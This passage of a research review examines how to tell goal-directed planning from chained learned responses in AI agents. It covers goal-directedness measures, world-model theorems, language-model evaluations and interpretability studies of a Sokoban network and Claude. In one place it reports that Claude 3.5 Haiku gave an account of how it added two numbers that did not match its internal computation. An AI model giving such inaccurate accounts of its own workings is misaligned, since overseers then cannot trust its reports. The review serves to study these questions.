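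## What can be proved about goals from behaviour alone?

Researchers have also looked for general answers, such as a formula that scores how goal-directed an agent is or a theorem about what any capable agent must know. Most of these proposals use only the agent's policy, so they give the same result for a planner and a response chain that share a policy. Such a proposal can distinguish a planner from a response chain only if it covers situations in which their policies differ.

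### How well a goal predicts the actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is roughly how much better than chance a goal predicts an agent's actions:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | x) − log (1/N) ) ]

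The sum runs over the agent's decisions. For each decision, d is the action the agent took, x is what it had observed and N is the number of options, so log (1/N) is the score of a random guess. π′ is a model of an agent that pursues the goal. Each level of success has one such model, which acts as randomly as it can while still reaching that level. The maximum is over these models and is reached by the one that best predicts the real agent, so an agent doesn't have to be good at reaching its goal to score above zero.

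In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. It can tell which, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. Other mice would score as follows:

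| Moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The last mouse scores as high as the third because running away from cheese every time is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that would give the last mouse a negative score.

Suppose the third mouse has only a reflex that makes it step left when there is a smell on the left. It still scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that works out where the cheese is and plans how to get it. Longer tasks don't distinguish the two either. If a task has ten moves with four options each, and only one sequence reaches the target, a planner and a chain of learned responses that both follow that sequence each score 10 × log 4, or 13.9.

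The scores differ once the environment includes a change that the two agents handle differently. Suppose the agent in the grid world chooses between fetching the key and walking straight to the door, which is locked in half the trials and open in the rest. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A planner is always right and scores 0.69. An agent that always fetches the key is right half the time, so the best model of it chooses at random, and the agent scores 0. The formula separates these two agents because the experimenter sometimes opened the door, but an agent that had learned a separate response to open doors would also score 0.69.

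MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that only correlate with them under those conditions.

### Is the key a means or an end?

One of their theorems applies directly to tools. If an agent's decision is linked to a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome, provided the measure covers every possible preference over each. For example, if fetching the key helps the agent reach the target only because the key opens the door, the agent looks at least as directed towards an open door as towards the target.

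An agent for which open doors had become conditioned reinforcers would score the same as one that opened doors to reach the target. An experimenter would have to remove the reward behind the door to tell the two agents apart.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter treats as possible goals. If these include the agent's own actions, every agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to take those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the agent ends up.

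The experiments in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" show that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is best read as a measure of evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. They used a small grid world with a cliff, enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal policy each time. The score for the stated goal fell as the goal got easier, because more policies could reach it and success was less likely to be deliberate. The agent's commitment to the goal may not have changed.

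### Agents, devices and random rewards

As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent or "just a device", and gives more prior weight to goals with short descriptions. A short goal that explains a long, winding route is therefore strong evidence for an agent, but a chain of learned responses that followed the same route would score just as highly.

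Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and propose a method that is easier to compute. It measures how much more likely a policy is to arise as a near-optimal policy for a randomly chosen reward than as a random choice among all policies. In experiments with ten situations and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy kept the agent in the same situation forever. By their measure, a response chain that Q-learning has trained well is goal-directed, because its policy is near-optimal for the reward it learned from.

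### Would the agent act differently if the key did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If keys jammed locks instead of opening them, an agent should leave the key on the floor. The definition gives a yes or no instead of a score. According to MacDermott and colleagues, it also requires someone to label by hand which variables describe what happens and which describe the mechanisms behind it.

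"Would adapt" does not specify how or when the agent adapts. If developers had trained a Q-learning agent from the start in rooms where keys jam locks, it would have learned a low value for fetching the key and would ignore the key. If adaptation through retraining counts, the agent meets the definition, although all its choices come from stored values. If developers instead train it in ordinary rooms, stop all learning and only then make the key jam, the agent still fetches the key every time and so does not meet the definition.

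The permissive reading describes the agent and its training together, so it is useful to a developer asking whether further training would lead the agent to exploit a faulty reward. But it can't distinguish a plan from a chain of learned responses, because reward shapes both.

Behaviour can show that an agent uses a key to reach a goal, rather than only chaining learned responses, only if its policy changes after the key is altered and before it gets any reward or penalty for using the altered key. The transition change tests require this, and an agent with an outdated successor representation fails them.

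### What a competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the belief criterion from another direction. They prove that an agent that can reach enough different goals must carry a model of its environment, which an experimenter can recover by watching how it chooses. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, and its rules stay the same over time.
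- The agent can get from any situation to any other, and it has at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent sees the whole situation, and it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals the agent has to reach in sequence, and δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent reaches a goal 90% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

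The second assumption excludes many tool tasks because some actions in them can't be undone. For example, the agent can't recover food that has fallen into a trap or a key that was used up opening a chest. The theorem covers such tasks only if someone resets them and the reset counts as part of the environment.

In the proof, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a worn lock opens on 70% of attempts and then relocks. The experimenter tells the agent to do one of two things: step left and then open the lock at most k times in ten attempts, or step right and then open it more than k times. The agent's first step shows which goal it treats as more achievable.

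An optimal agent steps right when k is 6 or less, because the lock will probably open more than six times, and steps left when k is 7 or more. The experimenter can infer from the switch at 7 that the lock opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More attempts narrow this range.

If p is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the recovered probability differs from it by at most

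√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it does so on sufficiently long goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times the true probability. An agent that sometimes fails, or that handles only goals of limited length, might never have learned that a key occasionally breaks.

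Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which breaks the fourth assumption. They still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

### Why one-step goals give no guarantee

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero, so it sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method could set one from the agent's choices. If an agent only has to reach goals immediately after its first action, even a perfect agent's choices put no limits on how likely any particular result is.

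Suppose the red key opens the door on 90% of attempts and the blue key on 80%. An agent whose only goal is to have the door open at the next step should take the red key. It should also take the red key if the chances are 20% and 10%. The agent only needs to know which key is better, and that is all we can infer from its choice.

Each link in a response chain is much like a one-step goal, because the response only has to produce the next cue. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a chain of any length to contain a model. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a single chain to a single target, because that agent would fail most of the goals in the proof.

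### A model that the agent need not use

An agent that meets the assumptions might still not plan. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not what the agent uses it for. In the worn lock example, an agent could have stored a first step for every value of k and only looked up the one it needed. An experimenter could still work out the lock's reliability from the agent's answers.

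*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for its first step and then acted optimally would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every either-or goal. We could infer nothing from its choices, so the proof doesn't work for a failure rate that high.

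Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, the goal "at most five successes in ten attempts" has 638 alternatives, each a different sequence of successes and failures. Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as one success or several failures in a row.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the whole situation. In that case, the best policy for these goals can be to pick the right first step and then move at random until the required events have happened. Very little of this behaviour looks like planning, apart from the first step. An agent can even reach a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world.

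### Old behaviour and new conditions

The recovered model describes the environment in which the agent is competent. If the key stops working, an agent that has stopped learning still has a model in which the key works.

Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues compare their own result with this theorem and show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose a lamp lights up at the same moment as the lock opens. An agent can predict both events, and reach any goal that involves them, without knowing whether the lamp triggers the lock or the lock triggers the lamp. But if somebody removes the bulb, the agent needs to know which triggers which to predict whether the lock will still open.

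This fits the behavioural tests, where changing the goal demands less of the agent than changing what the tool does.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt derive bounds on how well an agent's behaviour under new conditions can be predicted from its behaviour under old ones, even assuming that a world model guides the agent. Different world models can produce the same behaviour until conditions change. For example, an agent that has only used red, notched keys might represent the door as opening because of the key's colour or because of its notches. Either way, it would fetch the same key until the experimenter offered a red key without notches.

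### Lack of ability and lack of a goal

Measures based on success have another weakness, which is that an agent may fully pursue a goal and still be bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of MEG, although Everitt is also one of its authors. They divide what an agent achieves by what its abilities would allow:

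goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one of the tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, but every measurement contains a random error.

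With five blocks, a random tower averages 15 centimetres and the best possible one is 17.5. Suppose two models both build towers that average 16 centimetres. The first measures well enough to reach 17, so it scores 0.5 because it achieved half the gain over a random tower that it was capable of. The second is worse at measuring and could reach only 16, so it scores 1. Judging by their towers alone, the two models would seem equally committed to the task.

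To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues gave it each part of the task separately. For the tower, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks it believed were tallest. They used the same approach for three other tasks:

- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible
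- building those towers step by step, while 20% of actions went wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes appeared
- doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, though the gap was within the margin of error. Most of the others clearly didn't use all their abilities, and the models ranked in much the same order on every task.

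The main cause was that the models took too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

GPT-4o's results show why the correction matters. It built towers almost perfectly when told what to build, but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build, so its score was lower than theirs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes when it had to decide what to build, but its score was very high because it made similar mistakes when it only had to follow instructions.

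A low score can still have other causes. The model may be unable to plan how the parts of a task fit together. It may also have learned in training to keep its answers short, and so be pursuing a second goal that competes with the one in the prompt.

The score doesn't distinguish planning from chained responses either, because an agent that only chains well-trained responses could use its abilities fully and score 1. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about a simpler measure, the number of times a model measures a block before answering. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so repeated measuring could be habitual or deliberate.

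Testing the parts separately is still useful for the key tests. Before concluding that an agent fetches a useless key out of habit, an experimenter should check that it can recognise an open door and walk through it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, draw the same lesson from animal research, where failing to detect an ability doesn't show that the animal lacks it.

### A machine that looks up every answer

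*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, presents a more general argument against proving anything about an agent's mind from its behaviour. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and gives the next line. The machine could talk as sensibly as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the conversations did all the thinking.

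In the grid world, a table could likewise list the move a planner would make after every possible series of observations, including those in which the door is open, the key has broken or the agent receives a message that gems are worthless. An agent that used the table would pass any behavioural test of limited length without predicting or evaluating anything.

The usual reply is that no real agent has enough memory for a table of every layout. On a 10-by-10 grid, there are about 94 million ways to place the agent, the key, the door and the target. Each of the other 96 squares can be floor or wall, which brings the number of layouts to about 7 × 10³⁶. An agent with a trillion stored numbers could hold entries for only a tiny fraction of them. If it does well on layouts the experimenter picks at random after training, it must be using something more compact than a table.

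The argument from limited memory works against a lookup table, but not against a chain of learned responses. "Go to the key, then to the door, then to the target" takes very little memory and works in a huge number of layouts. Memory limits therefore help rule out a response chain only if the test also includes changes that make such rules fail, in so many combinations that the agent couldn't have stored a separate rule for each.

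The reply doesn't refute Block's own conclusion either, because he needed only the possibility of such a machine to show that intelligence depends on how behaviour comes about. The memory limit does give us good reason to doubt that any particular agent is such a machine.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score like MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that the score depends on the modeller's choices.

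One example replaces a mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. An observer then can't distinguish random movement from perfect pursuit of the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores zero for any goal it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal depends on the modeller. If the modeller counts the side from which the mouse falls in as part of the outcome, the mouse's movements do affect it.

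The example is less damaging if a score of zero means no evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. A key on one of two equally short paths creates the same situation, and the right response is to design a better test.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or just relief from hunger. Experimenters can rule out some of these by swapping the cheese for something else, but each new test leaves finer distinctions open.

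A test of tool use doesn't have to identify exactly what the agent wants. Suppose a blue key leads to gems and a red key leads to coins. When gems lose their value, the agent stops taking the blue key but keeps taking the red one. It may want coins, round things, or whatever is in the room with the coins. In each case, its choice of key depends on what the key leads to and what that is now worth.

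Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse, so each animal's best move depends on what the other will do. Calculating the best moves then quickly becomes impractical. This makes it hard to measure agents that work among people and other agents, though a laboratory test with one agent and one key avoids the problem.

They still accept that such measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear. They propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations under varying constraints. If the variations include broken tools and worthless goals, this is close to the tests psychologists already use.

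### What the intentional stance leaves open

Dennett's intentional stance offers a different response to Block's table. To take this stance is to treat a system as having beliefs and desires because that lets us predict it. Xu and Rivera summarise the view as roughly the claim that no observer-independent fact makes a system a goal-directed agent. For someone who accepts this, if treating Block's machine as a planner predicts everything it does, there is no further fact about whether it is really a planner.

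Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the intentional stance gives up on objective measurement, because several descriptions of an agent's goals may predict its behaviour equally well. This is true in the agent's training rooms, where "it wants to reach the target" and "it fetches keys and opens doors" predict the same moves. But the two descriptions predict different moves when a door is already open, and anyone can check which is right. A researcher who takes the intentional stance therefore still has reason to run the tests and to drop a description that fails them.

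Dennett's standard is weaker than the definition of goal-directed action used here, which requires the agent to represent where the key leads and to choose the key because of that representation. An agent with Block's table would satisfy Dennett's standard if its behaviour were flexible enough. Whether it satisfied the stricter definition would depend on how it arrived at each move, and two agents with the same policy can arrive at the same move in different ways.

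## When does looking inside the agent settle the question?

Researchers who can read and change a network's internal activity can check directly whether it plans or only chains learned responses. The best evidence comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and the evidence from language models is patchier.

### What an internal measurement has to show

A measurement favours a plan over a response chain only if it shows that the agent represents a later step or the target before acting on it, and that changing this representation changes the behaviour as expected under the plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) includes both requirements in its definition of a "causally represented plan". A simple model, such as a probe, must be able to read the agent's later actions from its present activity, and altering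 that activity must alter the reading and the actions together.

Predicting an agent's later step from its internal activity does not by itself show that the agent is using a tool to reach a goal. Suppose an agent has always trained in the same two rooms, and a probe predicts from its activity near the key that it will open a door ten moves later. The agent always opens the door ten moves later, so any internal state that marks its place on the route would predict this, and an agent that only chains learned responses has such states too.

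Probes on an agent's network activity might predict its later moves only because those moves are easy to guess from the board. To check for this, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, train a second set of probes on the board the agent sees and compare how well the two sets predict. They also set a stricter standard for planning, which requires the agent to evaluate possible plans by predicting their consequences.

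### Better play after standing still

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. For *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels with a model-free method and no built-in search procedure. The network has three layers of processing and runs through them three times before each move.

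Guez and colleagues' network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves. The researchers chose to define planning by behaviour, and one sign they looked for was better play with more time to think. When they made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

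A fixed response to the board should not improve with a delay, so this result is evidence against the simplest kind of chain. But it doesn't show what the network does with the extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that a network of the same design often walks in circles before it makes an irreversible move. On levels where an early push could ruin the solution, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early unless they gave it extra time.

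### Reading the route from the network

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and read the activity at a single square, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.

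These probes did far better than the ones that took the board as input. Across the whole board, their outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the probes' outputs matched its later moves more and more closely.

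In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe predicted the direction of pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network had not trained on the test levels, so it could not have memorised the routes.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the solution. Without edits, the agent took the short one. They then changed the network's activity so that it represented "never" on squares along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

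The table compares edits based on the probes with random edits of similar size, in 200 levels of each type:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe edit | Agent's path, random edit | Box's path, probe edit | Box's path, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits are a control, because any disturbance might change an agent's usual route. Some of them did send the agent the long way round, and their success rate varied greatly between sets. The probe edits worked much more often, especially in the third layer.

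The researchers specified only the first direction of the long route, so the network had to supply the remaining moves. A chain of learned responses might also have done this by reacting to each new square once the agent was on the long route. But in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edit also changed the later moves that the probe read from the network, as expected if the network had formed a plan.

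### Information that the agent may not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on behaviour. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well probes found information on hard levels and how often edits based on those probes changed the agent's action as intended. The table scores the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The last column shows the success rate of the edits.

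| What the probe reads | F1 score | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe often predicted the next box correctly, but editing the information it used rarely changed what the agent did. Someone who had only trained the probe might have concluded that the network chose a box and then acted on that choice.

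A failed edit doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information either. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activity at only one square, so the other squares still held the old route. Weak edits sometimes had no effect, and strong ones could make the agent act at random. Edits also tended to fail when they would have pushed a box into a position that made the puzzle unsolvable. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%.

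The figure for the agent's direction may be so much lower than Bush and colleagues' near-perfect result because they edited many squares at once, on simple levels designed to offer two routes. The network may also use the agent's direction only some of the time, which a later study helped explain.

### A plan stored in channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a more direct way to read the plan. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number means the agent will later push a box off that square in a particular direction. The researchers identified 59 "path channels" that held parts of the route for a box or the agent.

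They then erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, while still letting them respond to the current board. This cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To check that the difference did not come from the number of channels, they did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

Direct edits to the channels for box and agent movement changed the next action as intended in 88.1% of cases. Editing only the agent-movement channels did so in 53.2% of cases, because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The researchers say edits based on the earlier probes were less effective because those probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

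The channels that hold only the next action gave the highest score, up to 99.7%. That score is the weakest evidence of planning, because an agent that only chains learned responses must also have some internal state that determines its next move. The switch that starts or stops a language model's tool calls is limited as evidence for the same reason.

The connections between the path channels are more informative. They extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, so they encode where each push will move the box. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete at the same square, each weakens the other until only one stays active. After the researchers removed the connections that cause this, both routes stayed active.

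These results make it hard to describe the network as only a chain of learned responses. It represents later pushes, partly models their effects, and acts differently when the representation changes. It is less certain whether the network searches by comparing complete plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that it did not, because they could not find a representation of each plan's value. The 2025 study found competition between routes, but the activity in the channels does not record a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

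### What a language model represents about a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found a weak bias towards useless keys in its tests with keys, and also examined GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The researchers recorded this activity on grids without keys or doors, just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished.

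To reconstruct the grid, one probe labelled each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler linear probe reached only 39.1% on those grids. The better probe usually found the agent and the goal but also marked neighbouring squares. Its single best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

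Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Before the written reasoning, it got the next move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5%, while the accuracy of the reconstructed grid fell from 75% to 60%. The probe predicted longer sequences better before the reasoning, when it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

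However, a probe can beat random guessing without finding a stored plan. An agent crossing an open grid often repeats a move, so a probe that detects roughly where the goal lies can predict several moves. The researchers tried to limit this problem by testing probes of different sizes. The largest did not do best overall, which suggests that the probes were not computing the route themselves.

The model's actions were the best available on the reconstructed grid 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average would have been correct on the reconstructed one. That could mean the model was pursuing the goal with a faulty map. But its moves were the best available on the real grid more often, about 87% of the time, so the reconstruction is not a complete record of what the model acted on.

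The researchers also replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing it in a single layer did not change the action in any of 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer at once changed the action when they did this at the text describing the grid or at the point just before the answer. Neither success is much evidence of a plan, because replacing the activity at the grid description is close to showing the model a different grid, and replacing it just before the answer may only replace the model's decision.

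### A rhyme chosen before the line

An experiment on poetry gives better evidence that a language model can represent a later step and work towards it. In 2025 Anthropic described how its model Claude, given a first line ending in "grab it", completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had expected Claude to write word by word without much forethought.

Researchers found activity linked to "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break after the first line of a poem, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity and added activity linked to "green", the word at the end of the second line changed. The same edit had no effect at other points in the text. When they added activity for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

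The edits also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. For example, a line about a peaceful moonlit night became one about a white rabbit on a moonlit path. If the edits had only caused general damage, they would be unlikely to produce a sensible new line that leads to the chosen word. A chain in which each word triggers the next would not explain the change either, because the later word influenced the earlier ones.

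The researchers found such activity in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some cases. The experiment also concerned words rather than tools. To extend it to the key and the door, a researcher would have to change the model's representation of what the key does, then check whether the model still fetches the key.

### Whether written reasoning is evidence of a plan

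Language-model agents often write a plan before they act. The model reads the plan as it continues, so the plan can serve as memory and help determine the next action. If an agent writes that it will take the blue key to open a door in another room, it has represented the door before reaching it, wherever that information is stored in the network. But the agent may not follow the plan, as happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro in the tower-building tests.

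An explanation written after the fact can be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in school, which starts with the last digits and carries the one. But the researchers found one pathway inside the network that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

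Other text does reflect something inside the model. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activity of Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model seems to be on course to succeed. Pushing the activity towards "on course" made the model less likely to write phrases such as "wait" and change its approach to a maths problem, and more likely to say that its answer would be correct. Pushing the other way had the opposite effects.

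This estimate of success does not record which steps lead to the goal, so it is more like a stored value than a plan. It can also change for irrelevant reasons. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, then asked them to use it when naming things in programs. The copies wrote fewer comments explaining their code, so the amount of explanation depended partly on something unrelated to the programming problem.

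A model can have a plan it doesn't write down, as the rhyme experiment shows, but the lack of a written plan can still help explain a failure. When the grid-world researchers hid parts of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B, it retraced its steps and walked towards known dead ends. Its written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next move from its current position, and GPT-5.1-Thinking showed the same pattern.

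An experimenter can test whether an agent uses its written plan by editing the text before the agent acts. Suppose the agent must choose between a blue key and a red key. The experimenter could remove any statement of which key to take and change only what the text says about where each key leads. If the agent then chose the other key, its choice would depend on that information. Changing "take the blue key" to "take the red key" would be a poor test, because the agent might simply obey the new sentence.

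### What behaviour shows and what interventions add

Finding a plan inside the Sokoban network does not show which changes in the goal or the rules the network can adapt to, so behavioural tests are still needed. Its only input is the board, so it would get no signal if the targets stopped giving rewards after training, and it would probably keep planning routes to them. The connections that build its routes also encode the rule that each push moves a box one square. If pushes began to move boxes two squares, the network might keep planning for the old rule.

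Behavioural tests, by contrast, can show that an agent adapts without showing how. An agent that adapts when the rooms behind two corridors swap places may be planning when it sees the keys, or it may only be looking up values it corrected earlier by replay. A researcher could tell which by editing the agent's representation of the rooms as it chooses. The edit should change which key the agent takes if it is planning at that moment, but not if it is only looking up stored values. In that case, changing the stored values should change its choice.

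Internal interventions require knowing which activity to edit. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million adjustable numbers, and researchers have explained much of how it builds a route. GPT-OSS-20B has about 20 billion, and editing single layers did not change its moves. The silencing test that Schulz and Scheuber proposed requires the same kind of knowledge. Where researchers have it, they can use behaviour to learn which changes an agent responds to, and internal interventions to learn how it does so.
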